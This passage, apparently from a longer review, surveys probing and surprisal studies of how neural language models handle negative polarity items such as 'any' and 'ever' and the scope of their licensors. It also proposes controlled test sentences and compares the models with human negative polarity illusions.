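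In this table, "inside the scope" means inside the wider negation scope, which includes the subject, so the averages are hard to apply to the licensing scope. For detecting "not", the advantage was larger before the negation, where the subject is compared with earlier words, than after it, where words inside the licensing scope are compared with words after that scope. The difference was largest at the position just before the negation. That position contains the subject in "I don't know", but a comma outside the scope in "I went in early, not wanting anyone to see me". Kletz and colleagues point out that this mostly contrasts two forms of the verb, so some of the advantage comes from the type of sentence.

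The results for "any" and "some" also fit the theory only in part. If the models represented the licensing scope, words in it should be the best predictors. Their accuracy does fall more slowly with distance. RoBERTa-large was still above 70 per cent eight tokens after "not", but was below that for words in the subject four tokens before it. Yet words in the subject, which is in the same clause as the hidden word, also did better than earlier words at the same distance, although "any" is not normally acceptable in the subject.

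All the sentences in this comparison contain both "not" and an NPI, so the correct answers are always "yes" and "any". A classifier that favoured those answers for certain kinds of word would look more accurate wherever such words are common. Kletz and colleagues concede that general features of sentences with NPIs may have raised the overall accuracies. They argue that this does not explain the difference between zones, which is reasonable as long as the zones contain similar words.

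### The same test with "house" and "wrote"

To find out whether the advantage depends on negation, Kletz and colleagues repeated the first experiment with four words that are not licensors in place of "not". They trained classifiers to predict from a token's vector whether the sentence contained "house", "often", "big" or "wrote". They then compared tokens in the same clause as the word with tokens outside that clause, up to eight tokens away. All the results are for RoBERTa-large.

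| Word to detect | Same clause | Outside the clause | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | 83.7% | 79.0% | 4.7 points |
| often | 82.0% | 76.5% | 5.5 points |
| big | 80.5% | 79.4% | 1.1 points |
| wrote | 85.7% | 82.4% | 3.3 points |

In three of the four cases, the advantage is larger than the 2.6 points for "not" in the same model. A word's vector seems to contain more information about other words in its clause, whatever they are. Kletz and colleagues conclude that apparent knowledge of negation scope may be a special case of knowledge of clause boundaries. They also found that distance had a much stronger effect than scope or clause boundaries.

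The control has two weaknesses. Kletz and colleagues define a clause as a verb and everything that depends on it, including any clause joined to it by "and" or "but". Their negation scope excludes these joined clauses, and they warn that the advantages are not strictly comparable. The broader definition probably makes the advantages for the four words too small, because it counts some distant clauses as part of the same clause. Distance could make the advantages too large. Kletz and colleagues plotted the results by distance, but it is unclear whether the averages in the table weight each distance equally. If they do not, the advantages partly reflect that words in the same clause tend to be closer together.

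The control also covers only the detection of "not". RoBERTa-large's advantage of 8.7 points for "any" and "some" is larger than all four in the table, but the tasks are too different to show that licensing has an effect beyond that of the clause. A fairer comparison would hide a noun and test how well other tokens predict whether it was singular or plural. If tokens in the noun's clause were also about nine points more accurate than those outside it, licensing would not be needed to explain the advantage. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, use a comparable control for distance. They test sentences in which a licensor affects "any" and others in which "Paris" affects "France" at about the same distance.

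The results also don't transfer directly to an LSTM. A left-to-right network reads the subject before it reaches "n't", which rules out the eight comparisons before the negation, where the advantage for detecting "not" was larger. BERT and RoBERTa can also use a comma or "but" to the right of a word to identify where its clause ends, while an LSTM has not yet read either when it processes that word.

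The clause control would be easy to adapt to the 2018 experiment. The program would search the parse trees for "often" instead of "not" in the same position, as in "He has often [visited his brother], but he lives alone". A new probe would learn to distinguish words inside the bracketed phrase from words after it. If it did as well as the original probe, the hidden states would seem to mark the ends of verb phrases in general, not just negated ones.

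A network that gave such a result could still be handling NPIs systematically. Clause structure helps determine scope, so the network could store "not" and the current clause separately and work out the scope from them when needed, without storing scope itself. But clause structure does not fully determine scope, since a "because" clause can be inside or outside the scope of the same "not", as in the sentence about Kim and the party.

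### Sentences that separate the factors

Ordinary text rarely keeps distance, punctuation and clause boundaries constant while the scope changes, but constructed sentences can. In each pair below, the word to test is the eighth token in both sentences, counting commas, and is equally far from "not".

| Sentence | Word | Tokens after "not" | Comma since "not"? | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old man did not think she bought the books. | bought | 3 | no | yes |
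| The man who did not call her bought the books. | bought | 3 | no | no |
| She did not say that the man bought the books. | bought | 5 | no | yes |
| She did not call although the man bought the books. | bought | 5 | no | no |
| She did not want a small, noisy dog. | noisy | 5 | yes | yes |
| She did not see it, but noisy dogs were barking. | noisy | 5 | yes | no |

In "The man who did not call her bought the books", the licensor is inside a relative clause and the scope ends after "her" without punctuation. In the sentence about the old man, the scope continues through "she bought the books". A probe that relied on distance or punctuation would have to label "bought" the same way in both sentences. So would a probe that relied on the smallest clause, because "bought" and "not" are in different clauses in both sentences. But under the broader definition that Kletz and colleagues use, "she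 bought the books" belongs to the clause of "think", so clause membership could still explain a correct answer.

The sentences with "say" and "although" fill this gap. In both, the clause containing "bought" depends on the negated verb, so neither definition of a clause can distinguish the two sentences. The clause is a complement in the "say" sentence and adverbial in the "although" sentence. Under the rules Güven and colleagues use to match licensors with NPIs, negation can license an NPI in a complement clause, as in "I do not believe that she ever drank any milk", but not in an adverbial clause. "Although" is safer here than "because", which is ambiguous.

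"She did not want a small, noisy dog" tests whether a comma makes the probe end the scope too soon. Many commas are ambiguous until the next word arrives, but here the phrase "a small" still needs a noun, so the network has enough information at the comma to determine that the scope continues. In the sentence about barking dogs, the comma ends the scope. Comparing the two sentences controls for distance and punctuation, but not for clause boundaries.

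Conjunctions need a similar test because "and" was enough to mark the end of the scope in the published example with "never". Güven and colleagues note that licensing continues across verb phrases joined by "or", as in "She is not ever calling or ever answering", but does not extend to a coordinated clause with its own subject. The probe should therefore mark "answering" as inside the scope, and mark the scope as ended when a new clause has clearly begun.

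The experiment would need many verbs and conjunctions, with different ones in the training and test sentences, because a probe could otherwise just learn that "although" ends a scope. Kumon and Yanaka similarly draw one of their test sets from an entirely separate vocabulary.

The labels would also need checking by hand, because a parser may attach the "although" clause inside the negated verb phrase. Even if the original probe failed these tests, the network might still represent scope, because the probe might only have learned a shortcut that worked on its training data. The next step would be to train a new probe on sentences where the shortcuts fail. Fancellu and colleagues gained little when they removed easy sentences from their training data, and they concluded that they had too few hard ones. Jumelet and Hupkes had 112,299 sentences, so even if the scope ended without punctuation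 in only 5 per cent of them, there would be more than 5,000 to train on.

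## Quantifiers, questions and other licensors

The 2018 probe was trained on four licensors, and in most of its data the scope is a verb phrase right after "not" or "n't". If its accuracy means that the hidden states encode scope in general, the same method should also work for licensors whose scopes lie elsewhere in the sentence. Determiners are a hard case because their scopes differ by word. "Every" allows an NPI only in the rest of its noun phrase, while "no" also allows one in the verb phrase.

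### The two slots of a determiner

A determiner's restrictor is the rest of its noun phrase, and its nuclear scope is usually the verb phrase. In "Every dog barks", an example from *Introduction of Quantification in Frame Semantics* (2020), the restrictor is "dog" and the nuclear scope is "barks".

Let $A$ be the set of things that the restrictor describes, here the dogs, and $B$ the set that the nuclear scope describes, the things that bark. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) defines "every" as the relation that holds when $A$ is a subset of $B$. "No" and "some" have equally short definitions:

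$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{every}(A,B) &: \; A \subseteq B\\
\text{no}(A,B) &: \; A \cap B = \varnothing\\
\text{some}(A,B) &: \; A \cap B \neq \varnothing
\end{aligned}
$$

These definitions explain why "every" is downward-entailing only in its restrictor. If $A$ is a subset of $B$, so is any subset of $A$, but $A$ may not fit inside a smaller $B$. With "no", the two sets don't overlap, and shrinking either one cannot create an overlap, so both slots are downward-entailing. Neither slot of "some" is downward-entailing.

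NPIs follow the same pattern with other determiners. In a course handout from Queen Mary University of London, "few" allows "any hint" in both slots, while "some" and "many" allow it in neither. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) groups "each" and "all" with "every", and "few" and "at most" with "no".

### Labels for "every" and "no"

The tree patterns of Jumelet and Hupkes would give the wrong labels here. In a parse tree, the sister of "every" or "no" is the rest of its noun phrase, so a program that took the phrase to the right of the licensor as its scope would stop before the verb. For "no", it would also have to include the verb phrase, which is the sister of the whole noun phrase. "Nobody" doesn't cause this problem because it is a complete noun phrase by itself.

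A better program would first mark the parts of the sentence and then look up those in which the determiner licenses NPIs. Below, D is the determiner, R its restrictor and N its nuclear scope. The number labels follow the 2018 scheme: 2 for the licensor, 3 inside the scope, 4 for the NPI and 5 after the scope. Label 1 does not occur because no words come before the licensor.

```
word    Every  student  with  any  sense  left  early  .
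part    D      R        R     R    R      N     N      -
label   2      3        3     4    3      5     5      5

word    No     student  with  any  sense  left  early  .
part    D      R        R     R    R      N     N      -
label   2      3        3     4    3      3     3      5
```

The sentences differ only in their first word. At "early", the distance from the licensor, punctuation and clause structure are identical, yet the label is 5 after "every" and 3 after "no". A probe that had learned only that a licensor has appeared would predict 3 both times, and one that ended the scope at the end of the noun phrase would predict 5 both times.

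"Left" is a poor verb for the experiment, though. "Any sense left" can also mean "any remaining sense", so it is unclear at that word whether the restrictor has ended. "Complained" would avoid this ambiguity.

For determiners in other positions, the licensing scope can be narrower than the nuclear scope, just as the licensing scope of "not" is narrower than its negation scope. "She gave no student any advice" is acceptable and "She gave every student any advice" is odd, as the definitions predict. But the nuclear scope of "no student" in the first sentence is the set of people to whom she gave advice, so in meaning it also covers the words "She gave", and yet "Anyone gave no student advice" is unacceptable.

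Conditionals, like "every", license NPIs in only one of their two parts. "If anyone calls, Ann leaves" is acceptable, but "If Bob calls, anyone leaves" is not, at least without a free-choice reading. In *Universal Quantification and NPI Licensing*, Liu tries to reduce "every", "no", "only" and conditionals to a single universal quantifier that licenses NPIs in its restrictor. On that analysis, the "if" clause is the restrictor and the main clause is the nuclear scope, so the same program could label both conditionals and sentences with "every".

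### Quantifier scope in later work

Jumelet and Hupkes suggested in their conclusion that their method "would translate easily to the detection of the nuclear scope of quantifiers". No one appears to have published such a probe.

Most later work on quantifier scope in language models instead concerns which of two quantifiers takes scope over the other. "Every child climbed a tree" can mean that each child climbed some tree, with "every" taking scope over "a", or that they all climbed the same one. The first is the surface reading, which follows the order of the words, and the second is the inverse reading. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, compared the two readings in seven models from the BERT, GPT and Llama families. They placed each sentence after a story that fitted one reading or the other and measured the sentence's surprisal,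 the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the words. They counted lower surprisal after a story as a preference for the matching reading.

For English sentences like "Every child climbed a tree", six of the seven models significantly preferred the surface reading, as people do. For sentences like "A child climbed every tree", people also prefer the surface reading, in which one child climbs all the trees, but four models significantly preferred the inverse reading, in which different children climb different trees. The other three showed no significant difference.

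For both sentence types, the preferred story has several children and several trees, paired off. A bias toward that kind of story, or toward its wording, would explain both preferences even if the models did not use the order of the quantifiers. Fang and colleagues do not test for this. In any case, surprisal over a whole sentence does not show whether the hidden states mark the end of a restrictor.

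### Nine kinds of licensor

Researchers have studied the range of licensors more thoroughly than the boundaries of their scope. Warstadt and colleagues generated 136,000 English sentences from templates, covering two NPIs, "any" and "ever", in nine licensing environments. In the simplified examples below, brackets mark where an NPI is acceptable.

| Environment | Example |
|---|---|
| Adverbs | The guests rarely [saw any actors]. |
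| Conditionals | If [the guests saw any actors], they left. |
| Determiner negation | No [guests saw any actors]. |
| Sentential negation | The guests did not [see any actors]. |
| Only | Only the guests [saw any actors]. |
| Quantifiers | Every [guest who saw any actors] left. |
| Embedded questions | The boys wonder whether [the guests saw any actors]. |
| Simple questions | [Did the guests see any actors]? |
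| Superlatives | She bought the oldest [dish that the guests had ever seen]. |

For every environment except simple questions, the design crosses three yes-or-no features, so each set has eight sentences. The licensor is present or a similar word replaces it, as when "that" replaces "whether". The NPI is present or a similar word replaces it, as when "often" replaces "ever". And the NPI or its replacement is inside or outside the scope. With an NPI, only one combination is acceptable:

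| Licensor? | In scope? | Sentence with an NPI | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The boys wonder whether the doctors ever called. | yes |
| yes | no | The boys ever wonder whether the doctors called. | no |
| no | yes | The boys say that the doctors ever called. | no |
| no | no | The boys ever say that the doctors called. | no |

All four sentences with "often" are acceptable. None of the three features determines acceptability alone, so a model has to combine them. The scope of a simple question is the entire clause, so an NPI cannot appear outside it, and each set has only four sentences.

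Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people rate each of 500 sentences, and the ratings agreed with the intended labels 82.8 per cent of the time. Agreement was lower for "any" than for "ever", probably because of free-choice readings. Raters accepted only 55 per cent of the quantifier sentences labelled acceptable, the lowest rate among the licensors, and 4 per cent of those labelled unacceptable.

### Five methods, five pictures

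Warstadt and colleagues used this dataset to test BERT in five ways. Two of the scores are Matthews correlations, which are 1 for perfect classification and 0 when the answers are unrelated to the truth.

| Method | Task | Result for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Classify single sentences after extra training | 1.0 on environments in the training data; 0.58 on simple questions when these were left out |
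| Absolute pairs | Classify both sentences of a pair correctly | Nearly perfect when the NPI differs; worse when the licensor or scope differs |
| Gradient pairs | Give the acceptable sentence the higher score | Nearly perfect almost everywhere |
| Filling a gap | Prefer the right word with no extra training | 76 to 93 per cent for the NPI; much more variable for the licensor |
| Probing | Predict one of the three features | Licensor near ceiling; scope inconsistent |

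BERT's strong results on the gradient pairs don't establish that it has mastered NPIs, because that test is lenient. It also used a classifier that was built by training BERT itself on acceptability judgments, so some of the knowledge may have come from that training. The probes kept BERT frozen, and they are the only test here of what BERT encodes about scope before any extra training. The gap-filling pairs can't test scope because they can differ in only one word, and moving an NPI out of the scope changes the word order.

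Warstadt and colleagues ran the same probes on a bag-of-words baseline, which takes the largest value in each dimension across a sentence's GloVe vectors. This baseline also detected licensors almost perfectly. They suggest that the vectors of licensors share some property, most likely because licensors tend to occur near NPIs, and that BERT may rely on the same property. High accuracy at detecting licensors is therefore weak evidence that a model represents grammar. The baseline did worse on scope, and BERT outperformed it there.

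Even the scope feature tests less than its name suggests. In the example with "whether", the NPI follows the licensor when it is in scope and precedes it when it is not, so a probe can distinguish the two cases by word order alone. Warstadt and colleagues mention a separate set of 104 handwritten sentences with a condition their own design lacks, in which the NPI follows the licensor but is outside its scope. "The man who did not call bought any books" is a sentence of this kind.

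### A probe for downward contexts

Jumelet and colleagues took the licensing and non-licensing versions of these sentences and used them to study LSTMs. They trained five new networks with the same design and data as the Gulordava network, differing only in their random starting points. For each sentence, they took the hidden state directly before the NPI, for instance after "A lady rarely" and after "A lady sometimes". A linear probe had to say whether the context was downward-entailing, as after "rarely", or upward-entailing, as after "sometimes". (They count questions as downward-entailing, although Warstadt and colleagues point out that the theory does not cover them.)

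The probe was 97 per cent accurate when the training and test data both included all nine environments. A list of licensors could presumably do about as well, because "rarely" and "no" occur in the licensing environments and "sometimes" and "some" in the non-licensing ones. Jumelet and colleagues report no baseline with word vectors.

In their next, more informative test, they trained the probe on eight environments and tested it on the ninth, where it had to classify contexts with licensors that were absent from its training data. The table gives its accuracy on each environment. The last column is for another five networks, which Jumelet and colleagues trained on text without NPIs.

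| Environment left out | Normal training | Training without NPIs |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner negation | 97% | 94% |
| Only | 94% | 95% |
| Adverbs | 93% | 88% |
| Embedded questions | 93% | 89% |
| Sentential negation | 91% | 86% |
| Conditionals | 81% | 89% |
| Simple questions | 80% | 78% |
| Quantifiers | 78% | 77% |
| Superlatives | 66% | 57% |

Accuracy was above 90 per cent for five environments, where guessing would score 50 per cent, so their representations have a good deal in common with those of the others. The result for conditionals is less certain because it had a standard deviation of 16 points across the five networks. Quantifiers were among the weakest environments, so even recognising "every" as a licensor, without finding where its scope ends, depends partly on features that other licensors don't share. Training on the other environments barely helped with superlatives.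 Warstadt and colleagues also probed versions of BERT with extra training on eight environments, and these did poorly when the ninth was superlatives, quantifiers or adverbs.

One weakness of this test is that the environments share vocabulary. In the published examples, "some" replaces both "no" in determiner negation and "every" in the quantifier sentences. When determiner negation is left out, the probe may already have learned from the quantifier sentences that "some" goes with upward contexts. That could help with the upward half of the test, but not with recognizing "no".

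### Networks that have never read "any"

The network predicts the next word from its hidden state, so a probe on the state just before an NPI could score well by detecting that an NPI is likely to follow, even if the network represented no more general category of contexts. To rule this out, Jumelet and colleagues removed every sentence containing one of 40 NPI expressions from the Wikipedia data and trained the new networks on the rest. With no examples of "any" in their training data, these networks could not learn to predict it.

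A probe trained on all nine environments still reached 95 per cent. Results for environments left out of the probe's training were mostly a little lower than before, but Jumelet and colleagues report no significant drop. These results also weaken Warstadt and colleagues' explanation of the bag-of-words result. If licensors resembled each other only because they occur near NPIs, the resemblance should have disappeared with the NPIs.

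A few traces may have survived the filter, which spared expressions with both NPI and ordinary uses, such as "a bit" and "a thing". More importantly, licensors could resemble each other in other respects, since text containing "no", "rarely" or "only" differs from text containing "some", "sometimes" or "even" in many ways unrelated to entailment. Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the networks learned which inferences these contexts allow or some other property that the contexts share.

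### Comparing the probe with the output layer

To find out whether the network draws the same distinction when it predicts a word, Jumelet and colleagues compared weights. The probe has a single vector of 650 weights, $w$, which points from upward contexts to downward ones. The output layer has a vector of the same length, $v_x$, for each of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary. They computed the cosine of the angle between $w$ and each of these vectors,

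$$
\cos(w, v_x) = \frac{w \cdot v_x}{\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert v_x \rVert},
$$

and ranked the words from the highest cosine to the lowest.

The ranking is meaningful because the output layer gives each word $x$ the score $v_x \cdot h + b_x$. Moving the hidden state $h$ a distance $\delta$ in the direction of $w$ changes that score by

$$
\delta \, \lVert v_x \rVert \cos(w, v_x).
$$

Apart from differences in vector length, the top-ranked words are therefore the ones whose scores rise most when a hidden state becomes more "downward", as measured by the probe.

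Jumelet and colleagues found that eleven NPIs, including "any", "anyone", "ever" and "yet", had a median rank of 9 out of 50,000 in the ranking. The median would be around 25,000 if the NPIs were unrelated to the probe, and 6 if they occupied the first eleven places. The result is close to the best possible, even though the probe was trained only to separate two kinds of context, with no information about which words are NPIs.

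Results varied more for probes trained on a single environment. The median rank was 14 for adverbs, 16 for determiner negation and 28 for sentential negation, but 206 for quantifiers, 1,121 for conditionals and 14,124 for simple questions. A probe trained only to separate "not" from "really" can use any difference between those two words. Training on all nine environments favours what they have in common, which may be why the combined probe is closer to the NPIs than any single-environment probe.

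This is better evidence than accuracy alone because it connects the probe to weights the network uses for its own predictions, but it is still a correlation.

A high rank does not require a high cosine. In 650 dimensions, vectors that point in random directions are nearly at right angles, and their cosines typically differ from zero by about $1/\sqrt{650} \approx 0.04$. If the other words' vectors were random, a cosine of about 0.14 would be enough for ninth place, although identical directions have a cosine of 1. Most of the probe's vector could then be unrelated to NPIs. Jumelet and colleagues published the ranks but not the cosines.

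The choice of position also makes some alignment likely. A network that predicts NPIs well must have hidden states that lie further along the NPIs' output vectors in licensing contexts than in others. A linear classifier trained to separate these states will tend to find that direction, whatever information the network used to produce them. The networks trained without NPIs cannot be used to address this objection, because they never learned useful output vectors for NPIs.

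The formula describes what would happen if a hidden state moved along $w$, but the states a network actually produces may also differ in other directions, and those could matter more to its predictions. Testing this would require changing the hidden states directly, which nobody did.

### Removing one environment at a time

A network might also learn to connect NPIs with each licensor separately, for example that "any" often follows "rarely" and that it often follows "if". To test this, Jumelet and colleagues created nine more versions of the training data, each without the sentences in which an NPI follows a licensor from one environment. The version for adverbs leaves out "Mary rarely ate any cookies" but keeps "Mary rarely ate cookies", so the network still learns how "rarely" is used. They trained three networks on each version.

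They then checked how often a network gave the NPI a higher probability after the licensor than after its replacement, for instance, whether "ever" was more probable after "A lady rarely" than after "A lady sometimes". They also repeated the ranking with a probe for the filtered environment.

| Environment | Licensor preferred, all data | Licensor preferred, filtered | Median rank, all data | Median rank, filtered |
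|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 88% | 81% | 14 | 35 |
| Conditionals | 80% | 65% | 1,121 | 6,634 |
| Determiner negation | 93% | 89% | 16 | 622 |
| Sentential negation | 82% | 69% | 28 | 1,152 |
| Only | 84% | 74% | 449 | 1,418 |
| Quantifiers | 79% | 69% | 206 | 1,509 |
| Embedded questions | 85% | 83% | 82 | 297 |
| Simple questions | 72% | 68% | 14,124 | 28,670 |
| Superlatives | 76% | 72% | 1,248 | 3,288 |

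The preference for the licensor became weaker in every environment, so the networks rely partly on having read the licensor and an NPI together. But it always stayed above 50 per cent, even though a network that merely counted which words precede NPIs should have preferred "sometimes" to "rarely". The filter removed every sentence with an NPI anywhere after "rarely", while "sometimes" could still come before one, as in "He sometimes didn't eat anything".

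The ranks follow a similar pattern, except for simple questions, where the rank after filtering is no better than chance. Questions have no single word that signals licensing, so the network has to detect that "did" comes before the subject. It seems to need examples of NPIs in questions to link this word order to licensing.

Filtering is the strongest part of the 2021 study because it changes what a network can learn and shows the effect. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applies the method to many other constructions, and to transformers as well as LSTMs. The transformers predicted text better overall, but the LSTMs generalized equally well to the constructions the filter removed.

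### One category or several

NPIs differ in the licensors they accept, so a single signal for "licensing context" is not enough to predict them all. Güven and colleagues describe a hierarchy with "ever" at the permissive end and "either" at the strict end. "Does she ever drink milk?" is acceptable, but "Does she drink milk either?" is not, because "either" needs negation. To predict both words correctly, a network has to recognize what negation and questions share and also distinguish between them.

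Larger transformers have given mixed evidence of a shared category. Kumon and Yanaka copied the activity of individual components between runs on sentences with and without a licensor to find which components affected the probability of "any" and "ever". The important components differed across eight licensing constructions, whereas seven constructions that link a word such as "who" to a later gap relied on largely the same few. They conclude that transformers of this type lack the kind of single mechanism for NPIs that Jumelet and colleagues' account suggests.

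Tang (2026), in *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any*, found more overlap between licensors. Tang computed a single direction in the hidden states from sentences with negation, questions and conditionals. Removing it weakened the preference for "any" under negation in all 11 models that passed an initial check. In eight of them, it also weakened the preference under "only", "the first to" and "regret", which were not used to compute the direction. This is compatible with Kumon and Yanaka's finding, since different components can write the same information into a hidden state. In an LSTM, all the information kept about a licensor has to pass through the same recurrent layers, so the kind of separation Kumon and Yanaka found may have no clear counterpart.

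Tang's experiment also helps identify the shared category. Most of the nine environments in the 2021 study license "any" under more than one theory, so they cannot distinguish a network that registers downward entailment from one that registers, for instance, that an event may not have happened. "Perhaps" can distinguish them, because "Perhaps Tom bought something" leaves the purchase open but is not downward-entailing. In the 11 models, "perhaps" and similar words made "any" practically no more probable than it was in a plain statement. The Mandarin word for "what", which can mean "something" in contexts that leave the event open, became more probable after the equivalent adverbs, so the models can learn the other category when a language requires it. "Only" is harder to interpret. It raised the probability of "any", but on average by about a third as much as negation did.

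### The missing boundary

*Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021) divides knowledge of NPIs into three parts: which expressions are NPIs, which contexts license them, and where an NPI has to stand in relation to its licensor. The 2021 probes concern the second part, comparing "Every senator who had" with "Some senator who had", which changes the determiner but not the position. The 2018 probe used only a few negative words and varied the position. Neither design shows whether a network combines knowledge of licensing contexts with knowledge of position, as it must to handle "every".

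A small set of unfinished sentences would be enough for a first test:

| Sentence so far | Part of the sentence | Could "ever" come next? |
|---|---|---|
| Every student who had called and had | restrictor | yes |
| Every student who had called had | nuclear scope | no |
| No student who had called and had | restrictor | yes |
| No student who had called had | nuclear scope | yes |

All four sentences end in "had", so the current word can't distinguish them, and the distances differ by at most one word. A probe that recognizes only the type of licensor must give the same output for both sentences with "every". A probe that recognizes only the end of the restrictor must treat "no" like "every".

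A linear probe could pass this test by adding two separate signals, one for "no" and one for still being inside the restrictor, because either is enough to license "ever". Success would therefore show that the relevant information is readable, but not that the network stores scope as a single property. A further test could train the network on a corpus that excludes every sentence with an NPI in the nuclear scope of "no" but keeps those with an NPI in its restrictor, and see whether the network treats "no" like "every" or still allows "ever" after the second "had".

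## Whether the same network respects scope when it predicts words

If a network respects scope, "any" and "ever" should become more probable inside the scope of a licensor but not after the scope has ended. In 2018, two groups tested this on the Gulordava network and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Jumelet and Hupkes found that the network's predictions link NPIs to their licensors. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, concluded that neither of the English networks they tested had learned the right conditions for NPIs. Both conclusions can be right because the groups ran different tests: Jumelet and Hupkes removed the licensor, while Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues moved it.

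### Four versions of each sentence

Jumelet and Hupkes started with sentences from their corpus that contained a licensor and an "any" word. They made three more versions of each by removing the licensor, replacing the NPI with a PPI, or both:

| | With the licensor | Without the licensor |
|---|---|---|
| NPI | Bill did not buy any books (original) | Bill did buy any books |
| PPI | Bill did not buy some books | Bill did buy some books |

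They deleted "not" and "never" and changed "nobody" to "everybody". They left out sentences with "anymore", which has no positive counterpart.

One of their measures was the probability of the NPI or PPI given the words before it. The other was perplexity, which takes all the words so far into account. For the first $n$ words of a sentence, it is

$$
PP = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),
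$$

and a lower value means that the network predicted the words better. Jumelet and Hupkes stopped at the NPI or PPI, so "books" did not count.

The researchers expected "any" to be more probable with the licensor than without it, and "some" to be more probable without it. They also expected "any" to be more probable than "some" when the licensor was present, and less probable when it was absent. The word probabilities matched all four expectations in most sentences. The licensor's presence made the clearest difference for "any". The expected pattern was weaker for "some", which was more probable with the licensor in 30.1 per cent of sentences.

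Contrary to expectation, "Bill did not buy some" tended to have a lower perplexity than "Bill did buy some". This is probably a side effect of rewriting the sentences. When Jumelet and Hupkes compared the sentences without the NPI or PPI, the original still had a lower perplexity than the rewritten version in 92.7 per cent of cases. People wrote the originals, and deleting a word from a natural sentence often leaves an odd one. "Did buy", for example, is unusual unless the writer wants to emphasize "did". A lower perplexity for "Bill did not buy any" than for "Bill did buy any" is therefore weak evidence of licensing. So is the finding that "Bill did buy any" had a lower perplexity than "Bill did not buy some" in only 3.6 per cent of cases.

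Comparing "any" and "some" after the same words avoids this problem. Without the licensor, the network preferred "any" to "some" in only 17.3 per cent of sentences by perplexity and 19.1 per cent by word probability. These two figures should be identical, because the preceding words are the same, and Jumelet and Hupkes do not explain the difference. Adding the licensor made the network strongly prefer "any", which is good evidence that it links "any" to the licensor and not just to the surrounding words.

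The link weakened as the distance between the licensor and the NPI grew. Jumelet and Hupkes suggest that long distances may be too rare in text, since almost half of their pairs are only two positions apart. The averages therefore mostly reflect short distances.

The experiment does not test whether the licensor is in the right place. In every original sentence, the NPI is inside the licensor's scope, and the rewritten versions remove the licensor instead of moving it. A network that made "any" more probable after every "not", even outside its scope, would pass. The later tests on retrained LSTMs, which compared "rarely" with "sometimes", have the same limitation.

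### A "no" in the wrong place

Futrell and colleagues varied the position of the licensor. They wrote 26 sets of sentences on this pattern:

| Where "no" appears | Sentence | Is "ever" acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The bill that the senator likes has ever found support | no |
| Relative clause | The bill that no senator likes has ever found support | no |
| Main subject | No bill that the senator likes has ever found support | yes |
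| Both | No bill that no senator likes has ever found support | yes |

In a sentence that begins "The bill that no senator likes has ever", the scope of "no" ends before "has", so "no" cannot license "ever". A network that respected scope should give "ever" the same probability there as in the sentence without "no". Futrell and colleagues measured the surprisal of "ever" in bits, where one bit less means a word is twice as probable. They also tested "any" in sentences such as "The bill that no senator likes has found any support".

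A "no" in the main subject lowered the surprisal of both NPIs in the Gulordava network, as it should, but a "no" in the relative clause also lowered it, and this effect was highly significant for both words. A much larger LSTM, with more than 8,000 units per layer, gave the same result. *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (Wilcox, Qian and colleagues, 2019) reports that the misplaced "no" had at least as much effect as the correctly placed one.

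Distance might explain why the misplaced "no" was so effective. It comes four words before "ever" in "The bill that no senator likes has ever", whereas the correct licensor comes seven words before "ever" in "No bill that the senator likes has ever". If the network's trace of "no" fades over time, the trace of the misplaced "no" will be stronger when the network predicts "ever".

Futrell and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned that any negative word licenses an NPI anywhere later in the sentence. Alternatively, the networks may have learned a false link specific to relative clauses. It would also help to know whether "no" makes "ever" more probable relative to an ordinary adverb such as "often", because surprisal for "ever" alone could fall if the network assigns more probability to adverbs in general.

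The network registers some clause structure. When Futrell and colleagues had it complete openings such as "The author who the editor", it usually produced the two verb phrases the sentence needs, one for each clause. It could not reliably produce three when one relative clause was inside another. Its problem with "ever" is therefore unlikely to come from a complete failure to detect relative clauses.

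They found a similar problem in Japanese, where the order is reversed. The NPI "shika", roughly "only", comes before the negated verb that licenses it, and both must be in the same clause. An LSTM trained on Japanese Wikipedia learned to predict a negated verb after "shika". But when "shika" was in an embedded clause whose verb was not negated, the network wrongly predicted a negated main verb. In both languages, the networks had learned which words go together but not the structural limits on where they can do so.

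### The same illusion in readers

People can make a similar mistake, which psycholinguists call the negative polarity illusion. When they have to judge sentences quickly, English speakers rate "The authors that no critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment" as more acceptable than the version with "the critics". They also read "ever" faster after "no critics".

*Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (Zhang and Gibson, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments that found limits to the illusion. It disappears when people have as much time as they want, and it occurs with "no" or "few" in the relative clause but not with "did not" or "never".

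Zhang and Gibson explain both limits by imprecise memory. A reader may remember the two determiners in the wrong order, as in "No authors that the critics recommended", and "ever" is acceptable after that. Time pressure makes memory less precise, and readers are unlikely to confuse "did not" with "the". Rival theories explain the "did not" case less well. In one, readers infer that authors whom some critics recommended have not received acknowledgment, but they should be able to make the same inference with "did not".

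If Zhang and Gibson are right, determiners with similar meanings should be easier to confuse. They ran six untimed experiments with about 50 participants each. The illusion appeared with "many" and "few" (as in "Many authors that few critics recommended") and with "most" and "few", but not with "the" and "no". Across seven pairs of determiners, the strength of the illusion correlated at 0.88 with the words' similarity in three language models. This supports the theory, although seven pairs were too few for a formal test.

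An LSTM compresses the earlier words into vectors of fixed size, so its memory of the sentence is also imprecise, and it could make the same mistake for a similar reason. Testing it with "did not" would help, because the phrase should have little or no effect if the network is confusing determiners, but should still make "ever" more probable if the network responds to any earlier negation. Futrell and colleagues tested only "no".

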